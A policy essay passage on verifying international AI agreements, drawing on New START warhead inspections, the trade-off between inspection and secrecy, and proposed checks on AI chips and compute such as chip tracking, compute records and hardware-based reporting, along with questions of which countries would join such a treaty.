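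Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had also agreed at the Shenzhen summit that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included this. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes remarks by Xi from Xinhua, but they are about keeping AI under human control in general. Americans therefore cannot be sure that China thinks it promised anything about weapons.

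Even a written version would be hard to verify. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. An observer who sees a drone fire a missile cannot tell whether an officer or a computer program chose the target, and a software update could shift that choice from one to the other overnight. Records of orders would help, but no army is likely to show them to its main rival.

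A government could also keep the promise as worded without achieving much. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless clear limits define which decisions humans must make. An officer with five seconds to approve each target is involved in the decision, but he may only be agreeing with the computer. A government that intended to automate its weapons could make this promise as easily as any other government, so the promise reveals very little about a government's intentions.

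### Inspection that reveals too much

Each side could inspect the other to check compliance, but inspectors may learn things that make an attack or a theft easier. Coe and Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that this is the main reason countries spend so much on weapons when they could save money by agreeing to limits. Monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a country is complying, but not so much that it endangers the country's security. They find evidence of this trade-off in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and in the Cold War.

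United Nations inspectors searching for banned weapons in Iraq needed access to sites belonging to the security services that protected Saddam Hussein. The United States used the inspections to listen in on Iraqi military communications, and in December 1998 it began bombing Iraq within a day of the inspectors' withdrawal. Many foreign officials took Iraq's obstruction as a sign that it was hiding weapons, but American searchers found no stockpiles after the 2003 invasion. A government that had disarmed could still fear what inspectors would see, though Iraq also had other reasons to obstruct them, including a wish to keep Iran unsure whether it had banned weapons.

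An invented example shows when the trade-off prevents an agreement. Suppose an agreement is worth 5 to each of two countries. A country that cheats gains 4 if inspectors miss it and loses 6 if they catch it, so inspectors have to catch at least 40 percent of cheats to deter them. Inspections that thorough also expose secrets. If those secrets are worth 4 to the country that reveals them, it still gains 1 from the agreement and signs. If they are worth 8, it refuses, even if it has no wish to cheat.

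Negotiators can either find a method of inspection that detects as much cheating but exposes less, or raise the penalty so that less inspection is enough. If a cheat would lose 16 instead of 6, inspectors need to catch only 20 percent of cheating. If that cuts the exposure from 8 to 4, both countries sign. But the higher penalty makes false accusations more harmful, and no outside authority can force a great power to accept a penalty.

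### How Russia and the United States counted warheads

The United States and Russia took the first approach in New START, a nuclear treaty they signed in 2010. The treaty limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Satellites could count missile silos, but one missile can carry several warheads, and counting those required looking under the nose cone. Both countries keep their warhead designs secret.

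Each side therefore told the other how many warheads its missiles carried, and inspectors checked a sample:

1. Inspectors arrived in the country at short notice and named the base they wanted to visit.
2. The hosts told them how many warheads each missile at the base carried.
3. The inspectors chose one missile, and the hosts removed its nose cone.
4. The hosts put a cover over each warhead, so the inspectors could count the warheads without seeing their exact shape.
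5. If the hosts said that an object was not a warhead, the inspectors could check it with a radiation detector.

The inspectors learned little more than how many warheads a missile carried. Each country could make ten visits a year to bases with deployed weapons and eight more to sites with only non-deployed ones. If one missile in ten carried an undeclared warhead, and the inspectors used all ten visits on missile bases chosen at random, they would have a 65 percent chance of finding at least one in the first year and 96 percent within three years. They would probably miss a single extra warhead, but one more among 1,550 would hardly affect the balance of power.

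The negotiators also included only promises they could check. The treaty set no limit on warheads in storage, which would have been much harder to count.

The system depended on the hosts' cooperation. Both countries stopped inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic. Russia refused to resume them in 2022, suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023, and had still not readmitted inspectors when the treaty expired in February 2026. The United States could still watch Russian bases from space, but it could no longer inspect a missile to count its warheads.

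Inspectors can count AI chips, much as they can count warheads, without seeing the models that run on them. A rule about what a model can do is harder to check, because someone has to test the model itself, which is what its developer wants to keep secret. A small violation may also matter more than it would in nuclear arms control, where one hidden warhead changes little, because a single hidden AI project could produce a dangerous model.

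### Proposed checks on AI development

In 2020 a large group of researchers led by Miles Brundage published *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, which proposed ways for developers to prove claims about their work, such as measuring precisely how much computing power a project used. It mostly concerned developers that wanted to be believed. Researchers have since studied which methods would work against a government determined to hide a violation.

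In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper for the research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. They say inspectors first have to confirm that a country's declared projects follow the rules, and then that it has no undeclared ones. They add that even perfect verification cannot make a badly chosen rule useful. For example, a country might prove that it trained a model within the limit on computing power, but the model could still be dangerous.

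| Check | What it would establish | What it would expose | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared data centres and chip counts | How many AI chips a country has and where | The size and location of its computing power | Usable now for large sites |
| On-site inspection | That the declared chips are there | The site's layout and security, and perhaps models or data | Usable now |
| Records of computing use | What the declared chips did | The timing and purpose of projects, and perhaps code | Partly ready |
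| Hardware-based reporting | The same, continuously and without people reading the models | Little if it is secure, a great deal if it is not | Needs years of research or more |
| Intelligence gathering | Hidden sites and projects | Whatever the spies find, and their methods if their government publishes the evidence | In use now |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Violations that staff know about | Whatever else the staff reveal | Usable now, with uncertain results |

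Most of the other checks depend on chip counts. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million most advanced AI chips to the companies that own them, but identified the buildings that house only 15 percent of the chips. The search covered only large facilities and used public sources, so governments that could demand sales records would do better. But hundreds of thousands of chips, and perhaps millions, have no known owner.

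New chips are easier to track because so few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest patterns. Inspectors could track each chip from the factory to its data centre. A chip could later help to confirm its location by answering a signal from a trusted computer. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond and the signal has to travel both ways, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds cannot be more than 1,500 kilometres away. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates this method as new but not invasive.

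Verification is weakest for chips that a country bought before the agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden chips will be the first check to fail if developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing power, because smaller facilities are harder to tell from ordinary buildings. A treaty that governments could verify at signing might therefore become unverifiable later. This also happens in Gan's model of a pause, but there the cause is growth in computing power.

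On-site inspection needs no new technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates it as ready to use but notes that it takes a lot of staff and cannot provide continuous monitoring. For example, counting the chips in a data centre doesn't show how they were used before the inspector arrived. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that greater access, such as physical inspection, can often replace technical checks that nobody can yet build. This makes an early agreement more feasible, but it also brings back Coe and Vaynman's problem, since countries would have to admit their rivals' inspectors to their most sensitive data centres. Video inspection may be easier to accept, because it is intrusive mainly during camera installation.

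Records of computing use would cover the time between inspectors' visits. In 30 days, 10,000 chips can do 7.2 million hours of work. Suppose a developer's records account for 5.5 million hours, but the site's power use suggests that the chips were busy for 7 million. The developer would then have to explain the other 1.5 million. Inspectors could also rerun parts of a recorded project on computers that both sides trust to see whether the results match. If one record in 50 were false and rerunning always revealed it, checking a random sample of 150 records would catch at least one false record about 95 percent of the time.

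Such records can also help enforce limits on research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes checking training runs for forbidden methods and data. This would work only on chips that inspectors monitor, so it could not stop secret research elsewhere. But it would keep the results of that research out of the largest data centres, where they would be most useful.

Hardware-based reporting comes closest to the covers on the warheads. A chip could log its own activity, or a separate device could read the traffic between chips or measure their power use. Software would analyse the data and report only whether the rules had been followed. Baker and colleagues think logging on the chip could eventually give the clearest view of its use, but both countries would have to trust the chip's maker, and China may hesitate to rely on a report from an American chip. Separate devices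 that both sides had examined could avoid this problem, and some could be fitted to existing chips. But many of these technologies have yet to be built or thoroughly tested, and Baker and colleagues expect that, until there is substantial progress, a determined country could get around the hardware checks.

Countries that don't trust the monitoring may want a cruder method. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes two options. A country could show its rivals everything its chips are doing, which exposes the most secrets, or it could switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they have no power. Switching them off exposes very few secrets, but the country loses all the ordinary benefits of its chips.

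Intelligence agencies can investigate without the other side's permission and may find a secret project that no declared record would reveal, but their evidence is hard for third parties to check. A government may fail to convince anyone unless it publishes its evidence, and it may lose the source if it does.

Whistleblowers are most useful against large projects. If 500 people know about a violation, and each independently has a 0.5 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one will is 92 percent. If only 20 people know, the chance is about 10 percent. Each person's chance of reporting may be far lower in a country that imprisons people for revealing secrets. Interviews with staff have the same weakness, since they depend on how well staff can lie and what they fear will happen if they tell the truth.

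Baker and colleagues recommend combining several kinds of evidence, because each could catch violations that the others miss. If six independent checks each missed a violation half of the time, all six would miss it less than 2 percent of the time. But if each check also had a 5 percent chance of raising a false alarm, an innocent country would have a 26 percent chance of setting off at least one. Here too, a second inspection could keep a false alarm from ending the treaty. The checks are not fully independent, though, since a government that silences whistleblowers can also silence the people inspectors interview.

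### Who would join first

Neither the US nor China is likely to sign a strict AI treaty soon. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026).

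Countries with no advanced AI developers could sign most easily, because they would give up almost nothing. Countries that already regulate their developers strictly might follow. Nearly all of them would probably comply, but, as with shallow environmental treaties, their compliance would be poor evidence that the treaty had achieved much.

Suppose five countries are developing advanced AI. Three are cautious, and each has a 2 percent chance of causing a disaster in a given year. Two are reckless, and each has an 8 percent chance. Signing a treaty halves a country's risk.

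| Who signs | Chance of at least one disaster in a year |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 20% |
| The three cautious countries | 18% |
| The two reckless countries | 13% |
| All five | 11% |

The countries most willing to sign are the ones whose signatures help least. A treaty signed only by the cautious countries could even raise the total risk. If the reckless countries used the opportunity to pull ahead and their risk rose from 8 to 9.5 percent each, the total would be about 21 percent, slightly higher than with no treaty. Baker and colleagues similarly warn that, for some risks, one-sided compliance could put a country at a disadvantage while doing little to reduce the danger. But the reckless countries might slow down if they had been rushing mainly to keep up with the cautious ones.

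A small treaty could achieve more if its members controlled something that outsiders needed. The Netherlands, home of ASML, and South Korea, home of two of the three companies that make the fast memory in AI chips, could matter more than dozens of other signatories. So could Taiwan, although most governments do not recognise it as a state, which would complicate its membership. Together they could refuse to supply data centres that did not admit inspectors. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, used a similar incentive. Its members restricted trade in ozone-destroying chemicals with countries that stayed out, and every member of the United Nations eventually joined.

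Countries that joined to get chips might not be cautious, so their signatures would reveal little about their intentions. That would matter less if inspectors could see what they did. But the threat to withhold chips from countries outside the agreement works only while those countries have no other supplier. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said China was ordering few of the American chips it could still buy because it was trying to build its own, though he thought it was probably many years behind.

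China might also see a treaty among chip suppliers as an attempt to hold it back. In November 2026 the United States and nine partners, including Japan and South Korea, signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains. According to VOA, China's foreign ministry responded that it opposed closed and exclusive groups. The declaration does not limit anyone's AI development, so a treaty that did would probably meet a stronger objection.

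A treaty can also take effect only once enough important countries have joined. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change had to be ratified by 55 countries, including industrialised ones responsible for at least 55 percent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. An AI treaty could set a similar threshold for shares of computing power, so that cautious countries could sign without having to restrain themselves alone. But a country whose membership is essential can demand large concessions. After the United States refused to ratify Kyoto, the protocol could not take effect without Russia. Russia ratified it in 2004, a few months after the European Union agreed to support Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization.

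Cautious countries could test the checks on one another while they wait. Baker and colleagues call for pilot programmes and for experts to try to defeat the proposed devices. Allies have less to fear from one another's inspectors, so they could open a few data centres to inspection and find out which violations the inspectors miss and which secrets they learn. They would still need to let rivals examine the equipment, because a country that suspects its makers of spying may reject a device that allies accept.
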